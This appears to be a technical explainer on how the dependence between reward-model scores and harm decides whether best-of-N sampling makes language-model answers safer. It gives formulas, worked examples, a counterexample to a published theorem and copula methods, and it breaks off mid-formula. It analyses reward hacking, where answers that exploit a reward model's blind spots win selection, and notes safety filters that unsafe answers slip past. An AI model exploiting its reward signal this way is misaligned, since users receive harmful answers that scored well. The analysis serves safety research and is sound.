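# How the dependence between reward score and harm determines the safety of best-of-N sampling

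## What is best-of-N sampling, and how could it make answers less safe?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. N may be 4, 16, or several hundred. Developers like the method because it is simple and often works. If some answers are better than others and the scores reflect the difference, choosing the highest-scoring answer works better than taking the first one.

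A reward model that gives high scores mostly to good answers may still occasionally give one to a bad answer, and best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer even if that answer is bad. If some of the bad answers are harmful, such as medical advice that would injure someone who followed it, then whether drawing more answers makes the user safer depends on how common harmful answers are among those with the very highest scores.

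### From a prompt to one returned answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Asking the same question ten times may therefore produce ten different answers. For any one prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and each answer is one sample from that distribution.

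The scores come from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually train it on comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the network until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

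P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Because only gaps matter, adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt would not change these probabilities. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts, so a 3 on a cookery question may not mean the same thing as a 3 on a legal question.

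The number is a proxy score, meaning that it stands in for what people actually want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats the training of a reward model as lossy compression. Training combines truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities into one number, so answers that differ in ways people care about can get the same score, as in the survey's example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If an AI judge replaces the human raters, the reward model still makes errors, but they come from the judge's blind spots. When the score is meant to track correctness instead of preference, as in mathematics or programming, researchers often call the reward model a verifier.

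With both models in place, the procedure is short:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt, each independently of the rest.
2. Compute the proxy score of every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model in best-of-N sampling as a reranker. It selects among answers the language model could already give and leaves the language model unchanged. Best-of-N therefore cannot create a new kind of harmful answer, but it can make a rare kind common. The review also warns that a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

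### Where developers use it

The best-documented uses of best-of-N are in programming. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 uses it in a "high compute" mode. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 4*, uses "high compute" more narrowly, to label a set of benchmark results, and presents it as a way of producing those results, not as a setting for customers. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the repository's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. The share of problems solved rose from 72.5% to 79.4% for Claude Opus 4 and from 72.7% to 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's fine print, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, the company also selected answers by internal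 score on a test of command-line work and on two tests of science and mathematics questions.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the same three steps raised a later model's SWE-bench Verified score from 77.2% to 82.0%. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* similarly reports that returning the highest-scoring of a coding agent's five attempts raised its result from 60.6% to 66.4%. Both companies filter the attempts before scoring them, which is almost the same as plain best-of-N. Discarding the patches that fail a test and then taking the top score gives the same result as best-of-N with a score that places every failing patch below every passing one, except when all the attempts fail.

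By 2026, some coding products were using the term "best-of-N" more loosely. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists an option that requests "best-of-N runs" of up to four attempts, but mentions no scoring model that chooses among them. The coding editor Cursor has a command called best-of-n which, according to Cursor's *Worktrees*, gives the same task to several different models and lets the user choose among the results. An earlier version was closer to standard best-of-N sampling, because an automated judge evaluated all the parallel runs and chose one. In the later redesign, a supervising agent comments on the results, but the user decides.

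OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model as GPT-5.5 run with parallel test-time compute, a general term for making several attempts at once. Best-of-N is one of several ways to combine those attempts. OpenAI generally treats the safety results of plain GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for those of Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could matter. For any system that chooses among its attempts by score, the plain model's results are a good proxy only if high-scoring answers are no more harmful than ordinary ones. The benchmark gains above can't show whether this is true, because they measure how many programming problems were solved rather than how harmful the answers were.

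### Ten answers, two of them harmful

Harm here is a yes-or-no property of a prompt and answer taken together. For example, if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, an answer that recommends a dose dangerous for a small child is harmful. The same answer might be good advice for an adult asking about their own dose. Real harm comes in degrees, and people disagree about where it begins, but the calculations only require that someone has chosen a threshold beforehand.

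Suppose the model has only ten possible answers to the parent, all equally likely, and two are harmful. The probability that a single sampled answer is harmful, called the base harm rate p, is then 0.2.

The score rank u of an answer is the fraction of the model's answers to the same prompt that have a lower proxy score. Among the ten answers in this example, the lowest-scoring has u = 0 and the highest-scoring has u = 0.9. Jacobson and colleagues apply the same transformation and interpret the result as a win rate, the probability that a new sample from the model would score lower. Unlike raw scores, ranks can be compared across prompts, because a rank of 0.9 always means that 90% of the model's answers to that prompt score lower.

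The harm curve h(u) gives the probability that an answer is harmful given its rank. With ten answers, it is a list of zeros and ones. A real model has far too many possible answers to list, and those at a given rank will usually be a mixture of harmful and harmless. For example, h(0.99) = 0.05 would mean that one in twenty answers at the 99th percentile of reward score is harmful. The curve always averages to p over all ranks, because a reward model can change where harmful answers rank but not the total amount of harm.

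Users experience the selected harm rate, P_N, which is the probability that best-of-N returns a harmful answer. With N = 1 there is no selection, so P_1 equals p. Many experiments measure graded quality instead of harm. For them, the utility curve Q(u), the expected true quality of an answer at rank u, corresponds to h(u). If quality is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, Q(u) equals 1 − h(u).

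Three reward models could place the two dangerous answers quite differently while p stays at 0.2:

| Position of the two harmful answers | P_1 | P_4 | P_16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the bottom | 20% | 0.16% | less than one in a billion |
| Unrelated to score | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One at the top, one at the bottom | 20% | 34% | 81% |

When the two harmful answers have the lowest scores, the parent receives one only if every draw is harmful, which has probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, for four draws. When the score is unrelated to harm, selecting on it is the same as picking at random, so the rate of harmful answers stays at 20% (the table averages over all the positions the two answers might occupy). When a harmful answer has the top score, the parent receives it whenever it is drawn, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, for four draws and 81% for sixteen.

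### Why a good average ranking does not settle the matter

A natural way to grade a reward model is to take pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer and count how often the harmless one scores higher. The reward model in the bottom row of the table gets 8 of 16 pairs right, the same as chance. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish it from a reward model whose scores are unrelated to harm, even though at N = 16 one of the two returns a harmful answer four times as often as the other.

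Best-of-N can also increase harm when the reward model is much better than a coin flip at ranking harmless answers above harmful ones. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely answers, twenty of them harmful, and the reward model scores nineteen of the harmful answers below all the harmless ones and the other above them. It correctly orders 1,520 of the 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer, or 95%. The selected harm rate falls from 20% at N = 1 to 3.7% at N = 3, but then rises. It is back above 20% at N = 23, reaches 47% at N = 64, and approaches 100% as N grows further. A developer who tested only up to N = 4 would have accurately reported that the method cuts harm by about four-fifths.

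This happens because the pair count weights every part of the ranking equally, while best-of-N gives more weight to the top. On average, the returned answer has rank N/(N + 1), which is 0.8 for four draws and about 0.985 for sixty-four. As N rises, the lower 98% of the ranking matters less, however well the reward model has sorted it.

An average ranking is still quite informative about small N. The example depended on a harmful answer being in the one position where it does the most damage, but an average ranking doesn't rule that out. Experiments that measured outcomes other than harm suggest it is a real possibility. On a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dorner and colleagues found verifiers whose accuracy was nearly the same at small N but diverged as N increased. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, performance under best-of-N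 commonly rises with N at first and then falls.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that, over 1,000 prompts from a collection of IMDB film reviews, mean true reward improved as N went from 1 to 32, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model had rated as good rose from 104 to 210. Mean reward can therefore improve even as these errors become more common. The total number of unacceptable answers may still have fallen, because best-of-N moves more answers of every kind into the group rated as good.

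Some best-of-N systems first remove answers that a safety model flags, then use a reward model to rank the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes contamination (which unsafe answers get past the filter) from amplification (how strongly the reward model's ranking favors those answers). When amplification is strong, a little contamination is enough for the system to select unsafe answers often. This can happen even as the average errors of both models shrink to zero.

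### What the calculations assume

The mathematics makes three simplifying assumptions that real systems don't always meet. First, the N draws are independent, which excludes an agent that reads its earlier attempts before trying again. Second, all N draws come from the same language model, whereas Cursor's command collects candidates from several. Third, the language model and the reward model both stay fixed as N varies. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the same kind of score to change the language model itself, so the distribution of answers shifts during training.

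Scores are also continuous, meaning that two different answers never tie. Ranks then spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of the model's answers in each tenth of the scale. Pass-or-fail tests violate this badly, since half the answers may share the top score; Dorner and colleagues break such ties at random. (The ten-answer example gets away with its coarse ranks because the only ties are between copies of the same answer.)

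Finally, the analysis takes one prompt at a time and averages over prompts only at the end, because an average can hide prompts on which selection increases harm. Suppose a reward model ranks both harmful answers at the bottom on half of all prompts and ranks one of them at the top on the other half. At N = 4, the average harm rate is about 17%, slightly below the 20% without selection, even though it rises to 34% on half the prompts.

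## How does the chance of a harmful answer change as N grows?

The selected harm rate P_N depends on the harm curve h(u) and on the distribution of score ranks that best-of-N selects. This distribution is the same for every prompt, language model and scoring method, so only the harm curve differs between reward models. A short probability argument gives the distribution exactly.

### The formula for P_N

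A draw's score rank u is the probability that any other draw scores lower. The draws are independent, so the other N − 1 all score lower with probability u^(N−1), in which case best-of-N returns the draw with rank u. Any of the N draws could win, and ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 before selection, so the winner's rank has probability density N u^(N−1). As N grows, this density rises more steeply toward the top rank.

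A winner with rank u is harmful with probability h(u). Its victory over the other draws carries no further information about harm, because those draws were independent of it. Weighting h(u) by how often each rank wins gives

P_N = ∫₀¹ h(u) · N u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same integral for quality in general, with the utility curve Q(u) in place of h(u), and calls it standard. For N = 1, the weight is 1 at every rank, so the integral equals the base harm rate p. For N = 4, the weight is 4u³, which is 4 at the top rank and 0.5 at the median. At N = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of ranks, and at N = 256, 92% do.

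The formula does not include raw scores. If a developer adds 5 to every score, doubles them all or takes their exponentials, the answers stay in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same answer and P_N doesn't change. The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. A histogram of reward scores alone therefore contains no information about P_N, because such a rescaling could turn the highest scores into outliers or reshape the scores into a bell curve without changing any returned answer.

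### How far the base rate limits the damage

Suppose a developer knows p and nothing else about the harm curve. Best-of-N can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the N draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. It has no choice but to return one if all N draws are harmful, which has probability p^N. So

p^N ≤ P_N ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

Neither limit can be tightened without more information. A reward model that ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one reaches the upper limit, and one that does the opposite reaches the lower. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the harm curve is flat at p. The weights N u^(N−1) integrate to 1, so P_N = p for every N.

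A cruder ceiling is easier to remember:

P_N ≤ Np

N draws contain Np harmful answers on average, and the chance of at least one can't exceed that average. Both the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the average, Np, are therefore ceilings on the chance that best-of-N returns a harmful answer. For rare harms, the two are nearly equal until N gets close to 1/p. With p = 1%, the first ceiling is 14.9% and the second is 16% at N = 16, but at N = 64 they are 47% and 64%.

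The Np ceiling is useful when p is very small. If one answer in a million is harmful, best-of-64 returns a harmful answer at most 64 times in a million. The ceiling holds however the winner is chosen, so it covers any system that returns one of N independent attempts. If GPT-5.5 Pro worked that way, its harm rate would be at most N times that of plain GPT-5.5 on the same prompts, which gives some support to OpenAI's practice of treating the plain model's results as a proxy. But for a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, the ceiling at N = 64 is 47%, which is too high to be reassuring, so the developer needs to know something about the harm curve.

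### Correlation settles N = 2, and the top of the ranking settles large N

With two draws, the weight is 2u, a straight line. Write H for harm, equal to 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if not, and U for its rank. Then P_2 is twice the average of H × U. The covariance of H and U is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and the average rank is ½, so

P_2 − p = 2 Cov(H, U)

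Best-of-two therefore reduces harm exactly when harm and rank are negatively correlated. The pair count from the ten-answer example carries the same information. Let A be the fraction of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmless answer scores higher. Best-of-two returns a harmful answer if both draws are harmful, or if one is harmful and it wins:

P_2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − A)

The reward model that sorted 95% of pairs correctly with p = 20% therefore has P_2 = 4% + 1.6% = 5.6%. Given p, the share of pairs sorted correctly determines P_2, but not P_3 or P_64.

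For general N, the same algebra gives P_N − p = N Cov(H, U^(N−1)). As N grows, the change in the chance of harm depends on how harm covaries with a higher power of rank, which is close to zero except for answers ranked near the top. At N = 64, for example, U^63 is about 0.001 for an answer at rank 0.9 and 0.53 for an answer at rank 0.99.

As N grows without limit, the winner's rank approaches 1. With a thousand draws, the winner comes from outside the top 1% about four times in 100,000. P_N therefore approaches the limit of h(u) at the top of the ranking, regardless of the rest of the curve. If that limit is 0, enough draws will make the harm rate arbitrarily low. If it is 40%, the harm rate will approach 40% whether p was 1% or 30%.

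A small region at the top of the ranking can matter more as N grows, because the winner falls there more often. Gui and colleagues prove that if two curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of outcomes. If δ is one thousandth, any change to the harm curve in that region can shift P_2 by at most about 0.2 percentage points, P_64 by 6 and P_1024 by 64. Because correlation is a property of P_2, it barely reflects changes in this region, even when they change P_1024 substantially.

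### An example in which four draws help and sixty-four hurt

Imagine a reward model that recognizes most harmful answers and scores them below the median. A few harmful answers fool it completely, perhaps because they are fluent, detailed and confident in the way that human raters like, and these land in the top thousandth of the ranking. The harm curve has three flat pieces:

| Score rank u | h(u) | Contribution to p |
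|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.92% | 0.96 points |
| 0.5 to 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 to 1 | 40% | 0.04 points |

The base harm rate is 1%. Of every 100 harmful answers, the reward model places 96 in the lower half and 4 at the top.

The winner's rank lies below any level u with probability u^N, since all N draws must lie below it. With a curve made of flat pieces, that turns the integral into simple arithmetic:

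P_N = 1.92% × 0.5^N + 40% × (1 − 0.999^N)

| N | Harm from the lower half | Harm from the top 0.1% | P_N | Highest P_N possible with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96% | 0.04% | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.56% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.28% | 3.9% |
| 16 | under 0.0001% | 0.64% | 0.64% | 15% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47% |
| 256 | practically 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 92% |
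| 1,024 | practically 0 | 26% | 26% | over 99.9% |

Each added draw halves the chance of a harmful answer from the lower half of the ranking, and after a dozen draws that chance is negligible. The chance of a harmful answer from the top thousandth grows almost in proportion to N. The total chance falls to a minimum of 0.26% at N = 5, rises back above the base rate at N = 26, and approaches 40% as N continues to grow.

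Like the earlier reward model that sorted 95% of pairs correctly, this one looks good on average. It sorts 72% of harmful–harmless pairs correctly, and the correlation between harm and rank is −0.08. That is nearly half the strongest negative correlation possible here, because when only 1% of answers are harmful, a reward model that ranked all of them at the bottom would have a correlation of just −0.17.

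Suppose a developer retrained the reward model so that the 4% of harmful answers that had scored high moved to the lower half of scores with the other 96%. The correlation would move from −0.08 to −0.09, and the share of correctly sorted pairs would rise from 72% to 75%. Most people comparing the two reward models on these statistics would call them about equally good, but P_64, the chance of a harmful answer at N = 64, would fall from 2.5% to almost zero.

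### What one more sample changes

The turn at N = 5 can be explained exactly by looking at what happens when one more answer is drawn after the first N. The returned answer changes only if the new draw has the highest score so far. Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so this happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The hundredth draw changes the returned answer only 1% of the time, but doubling the number of draws changes it half the time, whether from 1 to 2 or from 512 to 1,024. This is a good reason to test best-of-N at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, since evenly spaced values would soon show little change.

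When the new draw does win, the rank of the returned answer jumps upward, and the probability of harm changes by however much h rises or falls over the ranks in between. The jump passes a given level u if the old winner was below u, which has probability u^N, and the new draw is above u, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in h at every level, each multiplied by the chance that the jump passes it, gives

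P_(N+1) − P_N = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dh(u)

Here dh(u) is the change in h at rank u. It equals the slope of h times a small step in rank where h is smooth, and the full height of the jump where h jumps. Gui and colleagues call this equation the marginal-value identity.

The factor u^N (1 − u), known as the kernel, determines how much each rank u matters when sample N + 1 is added. It is tiny at low ranks, because N draws have almost certainly produced something better already. It also shrinks to zero at the very top, because a single new draw is unlikely to rank that high. It peaks at u = N/(N + 1), or about 1 − 1/N. For the 65th sample, the peak is at rank 0.985, and nine tenths of the kernel's weight falls between 0.93 and 0.995. If the harm curve is flat across that band and has no large steps nearby, adding the 65th sample leaves the chance of a harmful answer almost unchanged.

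In the worked example, the curve changes at just two ranks. It drops by 1.92 points at 0.5 and rises by 40 points at 0.999, so

P_(N+1) − P_N = −1.92% × 0.5^N × 0.5 + 40% × 0.999^N × 0.001

Going from four draws to five removes 0.06 points of harm and adds 0.04. Going from five to six removes 0.03 and again adds 0.04, so the sixth draw and every one after it make the result worse.

A step at rank 0.999 begins to dominate the chance of harm at N = 5, even though the kernel peaks at a rank of only 0.83 there. Gui and colleagues summarize their bound by saying that the top δ of ranks has no visible effect until N is around 1/δ, which would be 1,000 here. That summary is fair for the share of correct answers, which their experiments measure, because that share is often around 50% and an error of 0.2 percentage points barely changes it. The same error is large relative to a harm rate of 0.26%.

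For rare harms a better guide is to compare the harm from the top with the base rate. While N is well below 1/δ, the top region contributes about N × δ × h_top to P_N, where h_top is the harm rate within it. This contribution reaches p when

N ≈ p / (δ × h_top)

In the example, the formula gives 0.01 / (0.001 × 0.4) = 25, which is within one of the exact answer and forty times smaller than 1/δ. Since δ × h_top is the chance that a single draw is a harmful answer from the top region, the ratio on the right is the inverse of the share of all harmful answers that the reward model places in that region. Here the share is 4%, or one in 25. If it were one in a thousand, P_N would take roughly a thousand draws to return to the base rate, provided that the region was small enough for the approximation still to hold.

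### How many times the curve can turn

P_N fell and then rose. Could a more complicated harm curve make it fall and rise again? If there were no limit on these reversals, measurements at small N would be little help in predicting P_N at larger N, and P_N might be about to fall even after rising for a while.

Gui and colleagues prove that, under best-of-N sampling, the curve of expected quality against N has no more turning points than the utility curve Q(u) has across ranks. When quality means only harmlessness, Q(u) = 1 − h(u), so the same limit applies to P_N and h(u). If harm falls steadily as rank increases, each added draw lowers the harm rate or leaves it unchanged. If harm falls and then rises, as in the worked example, P_N has at most one minimum, and once an extra draw has increased the harm rate, no later draw will reduce it.

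A turning point in h may also not show up in P_N. Suppose h drops by 0.1 points at rank 0.5 and then rises by 1 point at rank 0.9. The second draw removes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points of harm through the drop and adds 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points through the rise. P_N therefore increases from the start, and a developer who looks only at best-of-N results would not see the dip in h.

The proof adapts a piece of seventeenth-century algebra, Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than there are sign changes in its list of coefficients. To see the connection, take a harm curve made of flat pieces, with a step of height d₁ at rank u₁, d₂ at rank u₂ and so on up the ranking. The marginal-value identity becomes

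P_(N+1) − P_N = d₁(1 − u₁)u₁^N + d₂(1 − u₂)u₂^N + …

P_N switches between rising and falling when this sum changes sign. Suppose first that all the steps below some rank c go down and all those above it go up. Dividing the sum by c^N, which is positive, doesn't change its sign and leaves a factor of (u/c)^N in each term. As N grows, this factor shrinks for the downward steps, where u is smaller than c, and grows for the upward steps, where u is larger. The negative part of the sum therefore shrinks while the positive part grows, so the sum can cross zero only once.

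When the curve has more reversals, Gui and colleagues repeat the argument. They choose c between the last two groups of steps, divide by c^N, and differentiate with respect to N. Differentiating flips the sign of every term below c and leaves the signs above it unchanged, so the last two groups now have the same sign and there is one fewer sign change. Between any two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative has a zero, so each step removes at most one zero. Repeating the step once per reversal leaves a sum whose terms all have the same sign, which has no zeros. The original sum therefore has at most as many zeros as the harm curve has reversals.

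In the same expression, the term with the highest rank outweighs all the others when N is large. P_N therefore eventually rises if the last change in h before the top of the ranking is an increase, and falls if it is a decrease.

### A stronger theorem, and a counterexample

In June 2025, more than a year before this result, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues) presented a theorem that would make the shape of Q(u) almost irrelevant. The theorem covers a family of sampling methods that includes best-of-N, and any true reward that is bounded and non-negative. It states that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. The paper derives four possible patterns from this: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline (which it calls reward hacking), decline followed by improvement (reward grokking),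 and immediate decline.

Gui and colleagues would allow ten turning points in the best-of-N curve if Q(u) had ten. Khalaf and colleagues would allow one. A utility curve with three steps is enough to decide between them:

| Score rank u | Q(u) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0 |
| 0.9999 to 1 | 1 |

Ordinary answers are mediocre and score lowest. Good answers score higher, worthless answers that exploit the reward model score higher still, and a few superb answers score highest. The expected quality of the returned answer is 0.99^N − 0.5 × 0.9^N + 1 − 0.9999^N.

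| N | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | over 0.999 |

Quality improves until about N = 18, where it reaches 0.76, then falls to 0.055 near N = 460 and recovers almost completely. These two turning points show that the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues is false as stated. The true reward here lies between 0 and 1, as they require, and they verify the remaining conditions for best-of-N. The sudden steps don't matter, since smoothing them slightly would hardly change the numbers. The utility curve reverses twice, going up, down and up again, so the result of Gui and colleagues permits exactly the two turns that occur.

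Khalaf and colleagues' very short proof misapplies a classical theorem of Samuel Karlin's in one line. They write the slope of the best-of-N curve as the average, over winning ranks u, of the true reward multiplied by 1/N + ln u. This factor is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones, and the true reward is never negative, so for any fixed N the product changes sign only once as u increases. They then apply Karlin's result that if a function of u changes sign once, its average over the winning ranks changes sign at most once as N varies. But this result requires the function to stay the same as N varies, and 1/N + ln u changes with N. It crosses zero at rank 0.905 when N = 10 and at rank 0.990 when N = 100. In the counterexample, the crossing point moves past the good answers first, then the worthless ones, and finally the superb ones.

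The conference version seems to keep the claim. The slides for the talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, are also titled *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They define a method as greedy if stronger selection makes higher proxy scores more likely, and they include an informal theorem that any greedy method has at most one extremum. They place no condition on the true reward.

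The claim becomes correct if we add the condition that Q(u) has at most one turning point. The theorem of Gui and colleagues then implies that the best-of-N curve also has at most one, so the four histories are again the only ones. Many plausible reward models may well satisfy this condition. Where they don't, the error matters in practice, because Khalaf and colleagues propose to choose N by finding where the slope is zero. In the counterexample, the slope is zero both near N = 18, the best choice within any normal budget, and near N = 460, the worst choice of all.

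### Averages over prompts

The counterexample is probably contrived for a single prompt, but curves with several turns arise more naturally when an experiment averages over many prompts, as nearly all do. Gui and colleagues show that the integral still holds for an average, with the average curve in place of the individual ones. They also point out that the average curve can have several turning points even if each prompt's curve has only one, for instance if easy prompts peak at a low rank and hard prompts at a high one.

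Splitting the counterexample in two gives such a case. Half the prompts are ordinary questions with Q = 0.5 up to rank 0.9, 1 up to rank 0.99, and 0 above that, so best-of-N improves at first and then only gets worse as N grows. The other half are very hard problems that the language model solves once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model always scores the solution above the wrong answers, so Q is 0 up to rank 0.9999 and 1 above it, and more draws always help. The two utility curves add up to the one in the counterexample, so the average over all prompts is half the counterexample's value at every N. It rises from 0.27 to 0.37 at N = 10, falls to 0.05 at N = 1,000 and ends up near 0.5. The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues therefore holds for each prompt but not for the average that an experimenter would plot.

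Experimenters also have only a limited number of answers. They usually generate a fixed pool of K answers per prompt, score them all, and compute the average result of picking the highest-scoring of N answers drawn at random from the pool, for each N up to K. Gui and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this procedure, in which each turn in the computed curve must correspond to a turn in the measured quality of the pool's answers when they are sorted by score. Chance variation in which answers ended up in the pool can still produce a turn.

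A pool of K answers per prompt offers no guarantee about what happens when N exceeds K. In the worked example about harm, a pool of five answers per prompt would show a harm rate that falls with every draw. In the counterexample, a pool of 400 would show quality peaking at N = 18 and then declining to the edge of the plot, with no sign that it would recover.

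## Is it the correlation or the extreme tail that matters?

The correlation between harm and score rank determines what happens at N = 2, and the harm curve near the top determines what happens as N grows. A few hundred labeled answers are enough to estimate the correlation, but estimating the harm rate in the top thousandth of the ranking takes many thousands. The correlation alone doesn't determine that rate, which also depends on the form of the relationship between score and harm. Copulas are a statistical tool for varying this form while keeping the correlation fixed. Using them, one can construct two reward models with the same base harm rate of 1% and the same correlation of −0.5, yet as N grows, the selected harm rate goes to zero under one and to about 13% under the other.

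### Replacing both quantities by their ranks

To compare kinds of dependence, suppose each answer has a severity as well as a score. Severity measures how much damage the answer would do, and an answer counts as harmful when its severity passes some threshold. For the parent with the feverish toddler, severity might be how far the recommended dose exceeds a safe one.

A plot of score against severity changes shape if someone measures the dose in grams instead of milligrams per kilogram, or takes the logarithm of the score. Ranks remove that problem. Let U be an answer's score rank, as before, and let V be its severity rank, the fraction of the model's answers to the same prompt that are less severe. Each rank on its own is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so anything left to see in a plot of V against U is dependence. The copula is the joint distribution of the two ranks:

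C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v)

If score and severity are independent, C(u, v) = uv. If they always rank answers in the same order, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v.

By Sklar's theorem (1959), any joint distribution of two quantities consists of their individual distributions and a copula that links them. Conversely, combining any copula with any two individual distributions gives a valid joint distribution. We can therefore keep the base harm rate and the score distribution fixed and change only the copula.

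### From the copula to the harm curve

With a base harm rate of p, the harmful answers are the most severe fraction p, so an answer is harmful when V > 1 − p. To find the harm curve, take a narrow strip of score ranks between u and u + du. An answer lands in the strip with probability du. It lands there and is harmless with probability C(u + du, 1 − p) − C(u, 1 − p). Dividing the second probability by the first and letting the strip shrink gives the chance that an answer at rank u is harmless, which is the slope of the copula in the u direction. *Regression-type analysis for block maxima on block maxima* (2021) describes this as a well-known property of copulas. Harm is the complement:

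h(u) = 1 − ∂C(u, 1 − p)/∂u

If reward and harm are independent, C(u, 1 − p) = u(1 − p). Its slope in u is 1 − p, so h(u) = p at every rank.

Averaging this h(u) over the winning ranks gives P_N for any copula. The formula uses the copula only along the line v = 1 − p, so two copulas that agree there give the same P_N for every N, even if they differ elsewhere. This matters because evaluators often record harm only as yes or no, which determines the copula only along that line. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, translates the original French theorems and finds that Sklar proved uniqueness only for the values that the data can take. There is generally more than one way to extend the function beyond those values to a full copula. When both quantities are continuous, the copula is unique.

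Geenens argues that copula methods lose their purpose when a variable isn't continuous, because the dependence can no longer be separated from the individual distributions. This is a good objection to fitting a copula to yes-or-no labels and treating the fit as a finding, but it has less force against using copulas to generate examples. Any harm curve that averages to p corresponds to some copula, so the hidden severity, which is a modeling device, imposes no restriction until someone picks a copula family. That choice is an assumption about the part of the ranking that the labels don't show.

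### The statistical name for the returned answer's severity

Statisticians studied this selection problem long before language models. If we sort pairs of measurements by the first value, the second value in the top pair is called the concomitant of the largest first value. Under best-of-N, the severity of the returned answer is the concomitant of the highest score, and P_N is the probability that this severity exceeds the harm threshold. *On the Relation Between Extremal Dependence and Concomitants* (Khorrami Chokami and Kratz, 2023) traces the theory to selection procedures and to surveys where the quantity of interest is expensive to measure but items are easy to rank by something related to it. A reward model likewise ranks answers for a developer who can't ask experts to read them all. David and Nagaraja's textbook *Order Statistics* (2003) is a standard reference for concomitants.

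The simplest case is a pair of normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Severity then equals ρ times the score plus an independent normal noise term of standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). The highest of N scores is roughly √(2 ln N). For large N, as Hashorva (2018) shows in *Conditional limits of W_p scale mixture distributions*, the severity of the winner behaves like

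ρ√(2 ln N) + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term moves with N and the second does not. If ρ is positive, the winner's severity drifts upward and eventually passes any fixed threshold. If ρ is negative, it drifts downward and harm disappears.

The drift is extremely slow, since √(2 ln N) is only 3.7 at N = 1,000 and 5.3 at N = 1,000,000. For ρ = 0.3 and p = 1%, the harm rate is about 8% at N = 1,000 and 18% at N = 1,000,000, and reaching 50% takes around a hundred trillion draws. The harm rate can therefore stay moderate at every N that anyone will use, even though it approaches 100% as N grows.

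### Two reward models with the same correlation

The normal pair defines the Gaussian copula, whose harm curve is

h(u) = Φ((ρ z_u − z_p) / √(1 − ρ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, z_u is the standard normal quantile at rank u, and z_p is the quantile at rank 1 − p, so z_p is 2.33 when p is 1%.

The Student-t copula needs one more ingredient. Take a normal pair and divide both numbers by the same random quantity, which is usually near 1 but occasionally close to 0. When it is close to 0, both numbers become very large together, and each keeps its sign. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often that happens, with small ν making it common. The formula for the conditional distribution in *Modeling with Copulas and Vines in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2012) gives

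h(u) = T_(ν+1)((ρ x_u − x_p) / √((ν + x_u²)(1 − ρ²)/(ν + 1)))

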